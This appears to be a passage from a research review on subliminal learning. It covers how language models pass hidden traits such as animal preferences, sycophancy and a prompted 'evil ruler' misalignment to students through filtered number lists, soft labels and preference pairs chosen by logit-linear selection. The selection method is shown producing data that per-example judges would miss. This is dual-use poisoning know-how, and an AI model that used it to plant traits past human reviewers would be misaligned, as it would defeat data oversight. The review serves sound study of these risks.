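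In 13 of the 30 pairs, students gained more from a different model than from a teacher made from their own base model. Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B each gained about 30 points more from AMD-OLMo-1B than from their own-model teachers. A stronger preference in the teacher can't explain all 13 cases, because in five of them, the different model preferred bears less strongly than the student's own-model teacher did.

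If matching weights carried most of the trait, students should usually learn best from a teacher that shares their base model. However, the teacher's probabilities include the probability of "bear" itself, so strong transfer through soft labels is weak evidence about what number lists can carry.

### Swapping teacher and student

Transfer between models of different sizes can also be much stronger in one direction than in the other. With soft labels, Pythia-160M taught larger Pythia models about as well as it taught itself, but learned little from them. Relative size alone doesn't explain this. Pythia-410M is about 2.5 times as large as Pythia-160M, and Pythia-1B is about 2.5 times as large as Pythia-410M, but only the first pair showed a clear difference between directions. No pair among the 1B, 1.4B and 2.8B models showed one.

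The asymmetry also appears across families. AMD-OLMo-1B passed more of the preference to Pythia-1B than it received in return, and Qwen2.5-0.5B passed more to Qwen3-0.6B than it received. Transfer between AMD-OLMo-1B and Pythia-410M was about equal in both directions.

Pythia-160M was a comparatively good student when trained on number lists. Three other Pythia models of the same size, with different initializations and data orders, all passed a preference for dogs more strongly to Pythia-160M than to each other. When Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M were trained on each other's number lists, there was no reliable difference in average gain between the two directions.

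Even with full probabilities, the asymmetry depends on the loss used to train the student. The main experiments penalised a student for giving probability to tokens that had low probability under the teacher. Tang and colleagues also tried the reverse loss, which penalised the student for giving too little probability to tokens that had high probability under the teacher. With this loss, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M passed the preference to each other almost equally well.

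A model that teaches copies of itself well won't necessarily teach other models well. Tang and colleagues compared OLMo-1B models trained on three text collections, C4, Dolma and DCLM. The C4 model had the weakest transfer to copies of itself but was a comparatively strong teacher for the other two. The Dolma model learned well from the other two models' numbers, but its own numbers produced no significant transfer to the DCLM model. A model's strength as a teacher or student can also vary with the trait. Among four Pythia models, the differences between what a model passed on and what it received were much smaller for cats, lions and pigs than for dogs.

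This matters for the Qwen2.5 size comparison, where every student had the same 7B teacher. That teacher could teach copies of itself but may be unable to teach other models, which could explain all four null results. Training the 7B model on numbers generated by each of the other model sizes would test this.

### Selecting ordinary text instead of generating it

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, produced similar effects without having a teacher write anything. They started with existing preference pairs, which developers use to make models more helpful. Each pair has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The paper's method, logit-linear selection, picks the pairs that lean slightly towards a chosen trait.

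Shetty (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*, describes the procedure for a public collection called Tulu 2.5:

1. Write a system prompt $s$ for the trait, such as "You really love owls."
2. Have one model, the selector, calculate the probability of every answer with and without that prompt. The selector was OLMo2-7B-Instruct.
3. Score each pair by how much the prompt increases the selector's preference for the preferred answer.
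4. Keep the top tenth, and remove examples directly related to the trait.
5. Train a student on the remaining pairs with no system prompt, and test it for the trait.

For a prompt $p$ with preferred answer $r^+$ and rejected answer $r^-$, the score is

$$\Delta=\left(\log P[r^+\mid p,s]-\log P[r^-\mid p,s]\right)-\left(\log P[r^+\mid p]-\log P[r^-\mid p]\right)$$

Stanford adds that the method divides the score by the length of the response, so that long answers don't dominate, and discards negative scores.

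Suppose the pair contains two answers to a question about sleeping better. Without the owl prompt, the selector gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −103, a gap of 3. With the owl prompt, the figures are −102 and −107, a gap of 5. The prompt makes both answers less likely, but it lowers the rejected one more, so the score before dividing by length is $5-3=2$. The prompt therefore multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the gap had shrunk, the score would have been negative and the method would have discarded the pair.

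The student trains with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Neither answer has to mention owls. The preferred answer only has to be the one an owl-loving model would be slightly more likely to give.

### Why the selected pairs might work in other models

Aden-Ali and colleagues explain the effect by assuming that a model's log-probabilities are approximately linear in the following sense:

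$$\log P[r\mid p,s]\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle$$

Here $\phi(s)$ is a vector for the system prompt and $\psi(p,r)$ is a vector for the prompt and answer together. The angle brackets mean that one multiplies matching entries and adds the results. Each vector has roughly 10,000 entries, which is few compared with the number of possible texts. Writing $\emptyset$ for an empty system prompt, the score becomes

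$$\Delta\approx\langle\phi(s)-\phi(\emptyset),\ \psi(p,r^+)-\psi(p,r^-)\rangle$$

The first vector is the direction the owl prompt moves the model in, and the second is the direction training on the pair moves it in. A high score means the two vectors point partly the same way.

In a simplified case where the vectors have only two entries and the owl direction is $(1,0)$, three selected pairs might have training directions $(0.2,3)$, $(0.1,-5)$ and $(0.3,2)$. Each points mostly in a direction unrelated to owls, but they add up to $(0.6,0)$, which points entirely towards owls. A judge that reads one pair at a time would classify all three as unrelated to owls.

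This explains an effect on the selector itself. Transfer to other models also requires different models to have approximately the same $\psi$, an assumption that Syla and Li (2026) state explicitly in *Lecture 20*. A pair that points towards owls in OLMo would then do so in another model too. Shetty cites earlier work that gives this assumption some support. In that work, the linear structure was absent from untrained networks, emerged during pretraining and had similar patterns in different models, as one would expect if models learn it from human text.

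The formal theorem assumes that the selector and the student's starting model are approximately the same. Under that assumption, a student trained on the selected pairs will shift in a direction correlated with the effect of the system prompt. The theorem does not cover transfer to an unrelated family. That prediction depends on the extra assumption about $\psi$, which only experiments can confirm.

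### What the selected pairs did

The researchers tested three kinds of behaviour. For animals, they removed every training pair that mentioned the target animal, then counted how often students mentioned it in 100 answers to each of ten general-knowledge questions. In Shetty's example, a student explaining personal budgeting warns of "the elephant in the bushes", meaning a large unexpected bill. For languages, the training pairs were all in English, but students learned to answer in another language, such as Spanish. For misalignment, the system prompt described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity.

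*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* reports that the selected data still had their effect in models with different architectures. According to Stanford, the tests with other students covered animal preferences and misalignment, and both used OLMo2-7B-Instruct to select the data.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* also used logit-linear selection in its sycophancy and misalignment experiments, and the results give a reason to think that the shared signal is meaningful. A method called SALVE searches for a system prompt that makes the selected preferences more likely. For almost all the student models, at least one search produced a prompt that described the hidden trait well. So the selected pairs together favour a trait that different models can detect and that words can describe, even if no single pair reveals it.

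The selector didn't write the answers, so it couldn't have left traces of its weights in their wording. Quirks of its weights could still influence which pairs it picks, but there is no particular reason to expect them to affect a student from another family. The effect in students from other families is therefore good evidence that the trait passes through meaning.

It is less certain how faint the meaning is. Removing every mention of elephants can leave answers about ivory or safaris, and the evil-ruler prompt could favour answers that are openly more domineering. The animal prompt was also unusually strong, since it told the selector to mention the animal in everything it wrote. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* later tested the method on four other preference collections, but it used OLMo-2-1B as both selector and student, so those tests don't show whether traits transfer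 between families.

### Why do the experiments disagree?

The type of training text explains part of the conflict. Logit-linear selection uses whole prose answers, and filtered prose from biased teachers has also carried preferences to other families. In terms of the linear theory, $\psi$ may be similar across models for prose but differ more for number lists. This can't be the whole explanation, because the failed Qwen–OLMo experiments and the successful Pythia–OLMo experiments both used numbers, though they differed in several other ways.

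| | Blank and colleagues | Tang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Instruction-tuned, 0.5B to 14B | Pretrained only, 160M to 1B |
| Source of the teacher's preference | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
| Passes through the data | 2 in the standard recipe | Up to 20 |
| Student settings | One standard recipe | 30 or 35 |
| Comparison | Untrained model | Matching control students |

The difference in sensitivity could explain much of the disagreement. Tang and colleagues found that students had a 14% chance of beating all controls between Pythia and OLMo. If every student had that chance, six independent students would all fail about 40% of the time. Blank and colleagues reported six combinations of animal and direction between Qwen and OLMo. The comparison is rough, because Blank and colleagues' recipe works very well within Qwen, whereas the 14% includes many settings that work badly.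 Still, their null results are compatible with transfer as weak as that between Pythia and OLMo.

The length of training probably matters too, although weak transfer between different Pythia models was detectable well before the twentieth pass. Between different OLMo models, average transfer peaked after four or five passes. Two passes can be too few even when the teacher and student are the same model. Blank and colleagues found that Qwen students hadn't acquired a preference for peacocks after two passes but had after ten.

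The Qwen2.5-0.5B student acquired nothing noticeable from the 7B teacher, so small size alone doesn't make a student acquire traits from other models. The size of the teacher could still matter. Tang and colleagues used teachers with at most about a billion parameters in their number-list experiments, whereas Blank and colleagues used teachers with about seven billion.

A trait may pass more easily between models with compatible tokenizers. If a teacher produces too many 417s and the student also treats 417 as one token, the excess stays in that token. If the student's tokenizer splits 417 into 4, 1 and 7, the excess becomes a pattern across three predictions. Pythia and OLMo-1B have similar tokenizers, which might make transfer between them easier, but the Qwen2.5 models share a tokenizer and still showed no clear transfer. Soft labels nearly require compatible tokenizers in practice, because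 the student has to match the teacher's probability for each token. Tang and colleagues chose pairs whose tokenizers agreed on a large block of tokens and ignored the rest, so their 26 successes don't show that soft labels can transfer traits between models with very different tokenizers.

Instruction tuning is harder to assess. It could change how a model writes numbers, so that two models that once shared weak associations no longer express them the same way. In Pythia, much of a preference can be transmitted through how often each number appears, and a student can learn these frequencies without any information about the teacher's weights. Tang and colleagues note that in earlier experiments with instruction-tuned GPT, Qwen and Gemma models, shuffling the numbers between replies removed most of the transfer, which suggests that frequencies alone transmitted little in those models. But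 those models were also larger, and their teachers acquired their preferences differently. Repeating the OLMo experiments on one model before and after instruction tuning, with the same teachers' preferences and matching controls, would separate these explanations.

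## What changes when the student sees the teacher's full probabilities?

Preferences transfer faster when students train on a teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled text, and students that share the teacher's base model lose most of their advantage over other students. Much of this happens because the probabilities can include the name of the trait even when the text doesn't. When experimenters remove the name, part of the preference can still transfer, sometimes to models with unrelated weights.

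### What each kind of label teaches

Suppose an owl-loving teacher and its student both read "At night the woods were full of". With a hard label, the student sees only the token $y$ that the teacher sampled, and its loss is

$$L_{\text{hard}}=-\log p_S(y)$$

where $p_S$ is the student's probability. With soft labels, every token $v$ counts in proportion to the teacher's probability $p_T(v)$:

$$L_{\text{soft}}=-\sum_v p_T(v)\log p_S(v)$$

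With hard or soft labels, training pushes each logit by the target minus the student's current probability. A hard label sets the target to 1 for the sampled token and 0 for every other token, while soft labels use the teacher's probabilities as targets. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, the teacher sampled "sounds".

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the hard label | Push from soft labels |
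|---|---|---|---|---|
| sounds | 50% | 50% | +0.50 | 0 |
| life | 30% | 32% | −0.32 | −0.02 |
| stars | 14% | 17% | −0.17 | −0.03 |
| owls | 6% | 1% | −0.01 | +0.05 |

Training on the soft labels raises the student's probability of "owls" and of no other word, although "owls" never appears in the text. Hard labels would have the same effect on average if the experimenter kept every text, because the teacher would write "owls" 6% of the time. But the filter discards those texts, so "owls" is never the target at this position in the remaining ones, and training on hard labels makes it slightly less likely.

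A student with unrelated weights could learn from that 6% just as well, as long as its vocabulary contains "owls". But soft labels also provide more information about tokens unrelated to owls, which a student with matching weights could use too. Stronger transfer with soft labels is therefore not evidence for or against the parameter-level account.

### A teacher that writes nothing

In their soft-label experiments, Tang and colleagues had the student write the text. The teacher only supplied probabilities. It had acquired its preference from about 8,000 synthetic documents on other subjects that mention people's love of bears in passing. One describes the restoration of an old diner and says the bear was an obvious choice of name for its storytelling corner. Each training step then went as follows:

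1. The student read the first 64 tokens of each of 32 ordinary documents and wrote up to 128 more.
2. A filter dropped any continuation that mentioned an animal or a related word, such as "cub" or "grizzly".
3. The teacher and student each calculated a probability for every possible next token at every position in the remaining continuations.
4. Training adjusted the student to reduce the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

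The main experiments measured the difference by

$$\sum_v p_S(v)\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

averaged over positions. This reverses the roles of teacher and student in the usual soft-label loss, but the preference also passed with the usual version.

The filter removed about 25% of the continuations written by students of biased teachers and about 4% of those written by control students. The share it removed grew during training, presumably because the students wrote about the target animal more as they acquired the preference. Few references to the animal remained after filtering. Another model found them in 0.29% of the remaining continuations by students of biased teachers and 0.09% of those by control students.

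Transfer needed little training. After 157 steps, or about 5,000 continuations, every student gave the target animal a higher probability than its control did. The median gain was between 9 and 31 percentage points, depending on the animal. In the number-list experiments, transfer peaked only after several passes through 10,000 lists.

The choice of text made little difference. Students that trained on the real continuations of the documents gained about as much as students that trained on their own continuations. A few hundred distinct texts, reused many times, gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 texts did. This makes sense if the preference is in the probabilities, because a teacher with a preference for bears will give them a higher probability on almost any document.

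With soft labels, unlike with number lists, students had no advantage when they shared the teacher's base model, for any of the six animals that Tang and colleagues tested. For bears and lions, they tried all 100 combinations of teacher and student among ten versions of Pythia-160M. The type of label may not fully explain the contrast, because the soft-label and number-list experiments also gave teachers their preferences in different ways. Tang and colleagues also tried soft labels with a teacher that preferred lions and was trained in the same way as the number-list teachers. Its preference passed to students too, but they tested only students from the teacher's own base model.

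How strongly a teacher prefers bears doesn't determine how much of the preference its students acquire. Teachers trained on documents that mentioned bears only in the first quarter preferred them about as strongly as teachers trained on documents that mentioned them only in the last quarter, yet their students acquired far less of the preference. This might be because training ignored the teacher's probabilities over the students' 64-token prompts, which are about as long as the first quarter of a 200-word document. If a teacher gives bears a higher probability mainly near the start of a document, the probabilities used for training would show little of its preference. Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

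### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

Developers often store only the teacher's likeliest tokens at each position, to save space. To see what this does to a preference, Tang and colleagues kept only the top $K$ tokens, a set written $S_K$, and trained students on

$$\sum_{v\in S_K}p_T(v)\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

With Pythia-160M as both teacher and student, the preference for bears passed at every $K$ the researchers could evaluate. They excluded $K=1$ because those students became too bad at predicting ordinary text. The preference was strongest when $K$ was between 5 and 30, and weaker with all 50,304 tokens.

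A student can gain more of the preference from less information because truncation exaggerates the preference wherever "bear" is among the kept tokens. This loss is lowest when the student gives the discarded tokens no probability and divides their share proportionally among the kept ones. If the top ten tokens have a combined probability of 60% and "bear" has 3%, the student's target for "bear" rises to 5%. "Bear" was kept fairly often, since the biased teacher had bear-related tokens in its top ten more than a hundred times as often as the original model did. With a very small $K$, "bear" would usually be discarded.

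The researchers next removed the animals' names from the loss. For ten animals, including the bear, they found 43 tokens that spell one of the names, counting plurals, capitals and versions with a leading space. They deleted these tokens from both models' outputs before calculating any probabilities, then kept the top ten remaining tokens. The student's output layer was frozen, so the probability of "bear" could now rise only as a side effect of learning about other tokens.

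Transfer between identical models fell sharply but stayed above the control. When Pythia-160M taught the larger Pythia-410M, almost no transfer remained. So most of the preference had passed through the names, which any student with the same vocabulary can learn from. The rest transferred much better when the models matched.

This is some of the best evidence that soft labels can pass on a trait through meaning and shared parameters at once. The remainder could come from words like "grizzly" and "cub", which were still in the loss, but then Pythia-410M should have been able to learn from them too. The result for identical models comes from only three students of one teacher, though lions, eagles and most of the tree and colour preferences gave similar results. The comparison with a different student covers only one pair of models and one animal.

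### A word's neighbours can give it away

Madl found a much larger leak after removing only one token. The teacher was a pretrained language model fine-tuned to favour a single token, such as "seven" or a brand name. The student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on strings of random tokens, with the favoured token deleted from both models' outputs. On ordinary neutral prompts, the student's probability for a favoured number or animal word rose from about 0.00007 to about 0.5 in Pythia-410M and 0.6 in Qwen3.5-0.8B. For ten brand names, the average in Pythia was 0.40, with a range of 0.09 to 0.75.

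The explanation lies in the unembedding matrix, which has one row of numbers for each token. A token's logit is the product of its row $w_i$ and the model's final internal state $h$:

$$z_i=w_i\cdot h$$

The vocabulary is much larger than the number of entries in a row, so the rows can't all point in independent directions. Related words tend to have similar rows. For "seven", the closest rows include those for "eight", "nine" and "six".

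Suppose $h$ has only two entries, and the rows are $(1,0)$ for "seven", $(0.8,0.6)$ for "eight" and $(-0.6,0.8)$ for "teapot". Training the teacher to favour "seven" moves its internal state by $(1,0)$. This raises the logit of "seven" by 1 and that of "eight" by 0.8, and lowers that of "teapot" by 0.6. The student is trained to match only the changes to "eight" and "teapot". The only movement of its internal state that reproduces both is $(1,0)$, which also raises the logit of "seven" by 1.

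The same thing seems to happen in real models, which have far more dimensions. Madl found that movement in a single direction accounted for at least 99% of the differences between tokens in how much their logits rose.

To test whether the neighbours cause the leak, he edited the student's row for the favoured token, subtracting the part that could be built from the neighbours' rows. The probability of the favoured number or animal word fell from about 0.5 to below 0.001, and that of brand names fell from 0.40 to at most 0.0003. The model predicted ordinary text as well as before, and it could still learn the word if the loss included it. Removing the same number of random directions from the row instead didn't change the leak.

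The random edit is a weaker control than it sounds, because a row usually has little of its length in a few random directions. The targeted edit removes much more of the row and could make the token less competitive for that reason alone. Madl acknowledges the problem and reports other tests that leave the row untouched. Deleting the neighbours from the loss, along with the favoured token, had a clear effect:

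| Neighbours deleted from the loss | Probability of the favoured token |
|---|---|
| None | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.03 |

Deleting the same number of random tokens of similar frequency left the probability at 0.49. He also ran the reverse test without a biased teacher, adding probability to the neighbours in an ordinary model's outputs. When he added a total of 0.4, students trained on these outputs gave the missing token a probability of 0.13. Adding the same amount to random tokens had no visible effect. These tests are strong evidence that the neighbours carry the preference.

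They may also explain why Tang and colleagues found so little left over. Deleting 43 animal names removes "bear" and many of its likely neighbours, such as "bears" and "lion", while Madl's main test removed only the favoured token. His teachers also favoured their token much more strongly, so one would expect a larger leak.

This kind of leak doesn't require the teacher's full probabilities. When Madl trained students on only the most likely remaining token at each position, the favoured token still reached 0.51, compared with 0.55 with full probabilities. Using natural text weakened the effect much more. The gain was 0.15 on natural text with the favoured token deleted, compared with 0.49 on random tokens.

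### A message that isn't in the text

A student can use the neighbours even if its weights have nothing in common with the teacher's. Suppose we rotate all the student's rows in the "seven" example by 90 degrees, so that "seven" is $(0,1)$, "eight" is $(-0.6,0.8)$ and "teapot" is $(-0.8,-0.6)$. This changes every number but keeps the angles between the rows the same. To raise "eight" by 0.8 and lower "teapot" by 0.6, this student has to move by $(0,1)$, which again raises "seven" by 1. The result depends on which words lie close to which, and models learn much the same arrangement because they train on similar human writing.

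Madl compared Pythia-410M with a sibling trained on a deduplicated version of the same text. For each word tested, he took the forty tokens in each model whose rows were most similar to that word's. The two lists shared about 32 tokens on average, while random lists shared almost none. The preference passed to the sibling at least as well as to a student from the teacher's own base model. But his descriptions of the sibling conflict on whether it started from the same random weights, so this isn't a clean test of initialization.

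RedPajama-INCITE-3B provides better evidence. Other developers pretrained it on different data and at a different size, and it shares only its tokenizer with Pythia. Twelve favoured tokens reached an average probability of 0.58 in RedPajama students of Pythia teachers, compared with 0.53 in a typical Pythia student. Editing the token's row ended the leak in all four cases tested.

Transfer through the teacher's full probabilities is hard to attribute to either meaning or shared parameters. The text is random, so nobody could find the preference by reading it, yet an unrelated student still picks it up. In many cases the probabilities carry the meaning. Someone who saw that the teacher had raised the probabilities of "eight", "nine" and "six" could guess that it preferred a number. But Madl also found transfer for tokens whose neighbours reveal the trait less clearly.

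The effect fits the definition of the meaning-level channel, because unrelated models can learn from the same associations. Meaning seems easy to police because a careful reader might spot it, but a reader would not spot this effect. The division into two channels therefore combines two separate questions, whether someone can read the signal and whether a student needs related weights to use it. A vocabulary preference passed through probabilities can be unreadable to people and still be learned by a student with unrelated weights.

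These results don't show that every quirk can pass between unrelated models. The test used a preference for one token, which is about the simplest trait a language model can have, and the student had to use the same vocabulary as the teacher. For brand names that take several tokens, only the first token became more likely, and the student got no better at completing the name.

### Behaviour with no single word to remove

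Madl found a different pattern for sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's factual claims whether or not they are true. He measured how much more a student's agreement rose for false claims than for true ones, so a model that said "yes" more often to both equally would score zero. The student, Gemma-3-1B, trained on the teacher's probabilities with words of agreement and correction deleted, but still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. Also deleting those words' neighbours reduced this only to 59%, whereas a similar deletion nearly eliminated the preference for a single token.

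The sycophancy depended mainly on the model's inner weights. Students that could change only those weights acquired 66% of the teacher's effect, compared with 8% for students that could change only the output layer, or 21% with longer training. When Madl combined a sycophantic student's inner layers with the original model's output layer, the sycophancy remained. The opposite combination had almost none.

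A student with unrelated weights might also learn sycophancy from this teacher, so the result doesn't show that similar weights are necessary. The training prompts still contained users' claims, and the probabilities of many ordinary words could reveal whether the teacher was about to agree. Deleting up to a thousand of the most revealing tokens and their neighbours didn't remove the behaviour, so a few giveaway words are unlikely to explain it. A pattern spread over the whole vocabulary would be much harder to rule out.

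### Probabilities for numbers alone

A stricter approach is to show the student probabilities only for tokens that couldn't express the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contains a woman's name and in English otherwise. The teacher then continued number lists, and the student saw its probabilities for only the 29 tokens that can occur in such lists. After training on 90,000 lists, students responded in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names, and never to prompts with men's names or no name.

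With sampled numbers, a student needed 4.5 million lists, fifty times as many as with soft labels, and reached 17.0% at its best and 8.5% at the end. The two experiments used different kinds of teacher and different LoRA settings, so the factor of fifty can't be attributed to soft labels alone. But soft labels don't need leaked trait words to work, since none of the 29 tokens is a name or a French word.

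The reason is that probabilities reveal a lot about the teacher's internal state. For any two tokens,

$$\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=(w_i-w_j)\cdot h$$

so each ratio measures $h$ in one direction. Probabilities for 29 tokens give up to 28 such measurements at every position, while a sampled token gives one noisy hint. A student with the same weights can reproduce the measurements by moving its own state in the same directions, and the rule about French may come along with them.

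All of these students came from the teacher's own base model, so the experiment can't show whether an unrelated student would learn the rule. Dubiński and colleagues tested a student from another model family, Nemotron, in their letter-counting experiment, but they trained it on sampled answers rather than full probabilities. It scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for its control. Direct training on letter counting raised its score to 80.9%, so it could do the task.

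Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, analyse what happens when the student sees only a few dimensions of the teacher's internal state. They use the digit-recognition task, in which the student matches only a teacher's auxiliary outputs on images of noise. Each auxiliary output is a fixed mixture of the values in the last hidden layer, so three outputs show the student three directions of a layer that may have hundreds. In the simplest case, where teacher and student each take one small step, the student's digit logits change by about

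$$\eta\,\eta_T\,W_zK\,W_h^\top W_h\,K^\top W_z^\top(-g)$$

$\eta$ and $\eta_T$ are the student's and teacher's step sizes, and $-g$ is the change in digit logits that would most reduce the teacher's error. The matrix $W_z$ turns the hidden layer into digit logits, $W_h$ turns it into auxiliary outputs, and $K$ describes how an update on a noise image affects the hidden layer's response to a digit. The product $W_h^\top W_h$ is the bottleneck because, with three auxiliary outputs, its rank is at most three, and anything outside those directions is lost.

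The formula predicts better transfer with more outputs, and Li and colleagues report that experiments on the digit task confirmed this. But the limit applies to each noise image separately. Because $K$ differs from image to image, a student can learn about many more than three directions from thousands of images, which would explain how the students with three auxiliary outputs in Kitkana and Arora's experiments averaged 55% accuracy.

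Li and colleagues also found that transfer required a shared start, whereas Madl's vocabulary preferences transferred without one. The difference makes sense because two language models that learned from human text will both place "seven" near "eight", but the auxiliary outputs of a digit network are random mixtures, and nothing in training would align two networks' mixtures.

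## Which tokens in sampled text carry the trait?

A student trained on sampled text never sees the teacher's probabilities, so it can only pick up the trait from which tokens the teacher sampled and where they appear. To find which tokens matter, researchers change or delete parts of the teacher's number lists and train new students on the edited lists. In several instruction-tuned models, most of the effect comes from a small share of positions, where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. In small Pythia models, the frequency of each number can carry much of the effect.

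### Owls and the number 087

Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed in *It's Owl in the Numbers* (2025) that some numbers are coupled to animal names, which they call token entanglement. In their example, raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087", and vice versa. An owl-loving teacher would then write "087" slightly more often than it otherwise would, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to name owls.

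Zur and colleagues trace the overlap between tokens to the unembedding matrix. They argue that the matrix has too little space to keep even unrelated tokens from overlapping. In Madl's soft-label experiments, "seven" and "eight", which have similar rows in the matrix, rose together.

The overlap this forces is small but could be enough. In 4,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, and the largest cosine between "owl" and any of 1,000 numbers would be about 0.05. Suppose the owl prompt raises the logit of "owl" by 10 by moving the model's internal state along that token's row. If all rows have the same length, the logit of the number with the largest overlap rises by 0.5, which multiplies its odds against an unaffected number by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. A student could easily learn that from thousands of lists. But the prompt would have to move the state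 this way while the model is writing numbers, not only while it is naming an animal.

Zur and colleagues tested the link between numbers and animals without training a model. Telling Qwen2.5-7B in the system prompt that it loves the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. With 087 instead, "owl" rose from a probability of 1% to become one of the five most likely answers. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, while training on number lists had worked for 7 of them in the original experiments. Both methods worked for bears, cats and penguins, and neither worked for bulls, dogs and lions. For most animals, the linked numbers also appeared more often in that animal's training lists than in other animals' lists.

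This is decent evidence that particular numbers and animals are connected in some models. It is weaker evidence about what connects them, because a number in the prompt passes through the whole network, and the unembedding matrix is only the last step.

One independent follow-up reproduced only half of the link in Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model. When the prompt expressed love for an animal, the animal's score rose steadily through the layers, but the scores of its five most strongly linked numbers stayed almost flat. The follow-up also found that the logit increases Zur and colleagues had published varied mostly between animals. For peacocks, the numbers' logits all rose by around 9, while for octopuses even the most favoured number's logit fell slightly. If every number's logit rises by the same amount, their relative probabilities don't change, so a list of numbers looks the same as before.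 Picking the largest of a thousand increases will also always produce a "linked" number. But the follow-up was done in one night and assumed that a 1B model has the same linked numbers as an 8B one. It also can't explain why the linked numbers were more common in the right animal's training lists.

In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) measured how the similarity between a number's row and an animal's row correlated with how strongly the number promoted the animal in a prompt, using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens. The average correlation was 0.19 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.11 in the 70B version, so the similarity accounts for only 1% to 4% of the variation.

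The explanation also assumes that a number is a single token. Qwen models split numbers into digits, so they have no single token for "087". In two small Qwen3 models, Velmurugan scored three-digit numbers one digit at a time and found no positive link between animals and numbers. Averaging the score per digit over numbers of different lengths produced a positive correlation, but it disappeared after a correction for length.

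### Does the trait need rare tokens?

Numbers like 087 usually have a low probability, so Zur and colleagues predicted that transfer would weaken if the teacher couldn't write them. They generated lists with GPT-4.1 nano and allowed only tokens with a probability above 5%. The students' rate of owl answers fell from 60% to about 28%. Zur and colleagues conclude that rare tokens contribute to the effect but don't fully explain it.

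Excluding tokens with a probability below 5% may overstate how much of the trait rare tokens carry. A model asked for arbitrary numbers can spread its probability over hundreds of them, most of them below 5%. The cutoff therefore removes the entangled numbers along with much of the variety in the lists and whatever else depended on that variety.

Schrodi and colleagues then showed that neither entangled nor rare tokens are necessary. According to Blank and colleagues, students still acquired the preference when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal. Zur and colleagues had suggested that 30,000 sampled numbers reveal the teacher's probabilities, including those of unlikely tokens. Schrodi and colleagues prevented this by having teachers write with greedy sampling, which always takes the most likely token.

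Nief and colleagues varied the sampling more gradually by changing the temperature $T$, which rescales the logits before the model draws a token:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and greedy sampling is the limit as $T$ approaches zero. Qwen students acquired a preference for cats best from teachers sampled greedily, so unlikely tokens seem to hinder the transfer of that preference. For eagles, however, higher temperatures, which give unlikely tokens more probability, worked better.

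Nief and colleagues suspect that the difference lies in how confident each teacher is. Suppose that at some point in a list, a neutral model gives the digit 7 a probability of 55% and the digit 2 a probability of 45%, while a cat-loving teacher gives 7 45% and 2 55%. With ordinary sampling, the teacher writes 2 ten percentage points more often than the neutral model. With greedy sampling, the teacher always writes 2 and the neutral model never does, so the signal is ten times as large. But if loving eagles lowers the probability of 7 from 70% to 60%, ordinary sampling preserves the ten-point shift, while greedy sampling erases it because both models always write 7.

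They didn't check this against the teachers' actual probabilities. If it is right, failed transfer under greedy sampling doesn't show that rare tokens carried the trait. In the eagle example, the shift that disappears is between two common digits. Nief and colleagues also found that the random seed used to generate the lists affected the strength of transfer much more than the seed used to train the student. This may be because a limited number of positions in the lists account for most of the transfer.

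### Positions where teachers disagree

Schrodi and colleagues call these positions divergence tokens. To find them in a cat-loving teacher's lists, an experimenter needs comparison teachers that love other animals. All of them read the cat-loving teacher's list up to each position, and the experimenter records which token each would write next. In this invented example, the request was to continue 145, 267 and 389, and each number is one token:

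| List so far | Cat-loving teacher writes | Dog-loving teacher would write | Lion-loving teacher would write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145, 267, 389 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 145, 267, 389, 412 | 533 | 533 | 533 |
| 145, 267, 389, 412, 533 | **654** | 645 | 654 |
| 145, 267, 389, 412, 533, 654 | 871 | 871 | 871 |

Only 654 is a divergence token. All the teachers have to read the same text, because otherwise nearly every number after the first disagreement would seem to differ.

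The experimenter can then mask the divergence tokens. The number 654 stays in the list, so the student still reads it before predicting 871, but it receives no training towards writing 654 itself. With a mask $m_t$ that is 0 at masked positions and 1 elsewhere, the loss becomes

$$L=-\frac{\sum_t m_t\log p_S(y_t\mid y_{<t},x)}{\sum_t m_t}$$

where $x$ is the request and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. Reversing the mask trains the student on the divergence tokens alone.

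According to Amjith and colleagues' summary, Schrodi and colleagues found that masking the divergence tokens removed most of the transfer. Part of this follows from the method, because if two greedy teachers write the same number after the same text, that number gives the student no information about which of them wrote it. Whatever makes one student prefer cats and another dogs must therefore come from the places where the lists differ. The more informative finding is that so few positions can be enough to transfer the trait.

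Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested this independently on Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen2.5-3B and OLMo-3-7B, with three target animals each and ten training runs per condition. About 10% of the tokens were divergence tokens. The researchers compared students trained only on divergence tokens with students trained only on the others, and limited both groups to 10% of the data to keep the amounts equal. In most cases this split separated strong from weak transfer better than any other method they tried, though it worked less well in OLMo.

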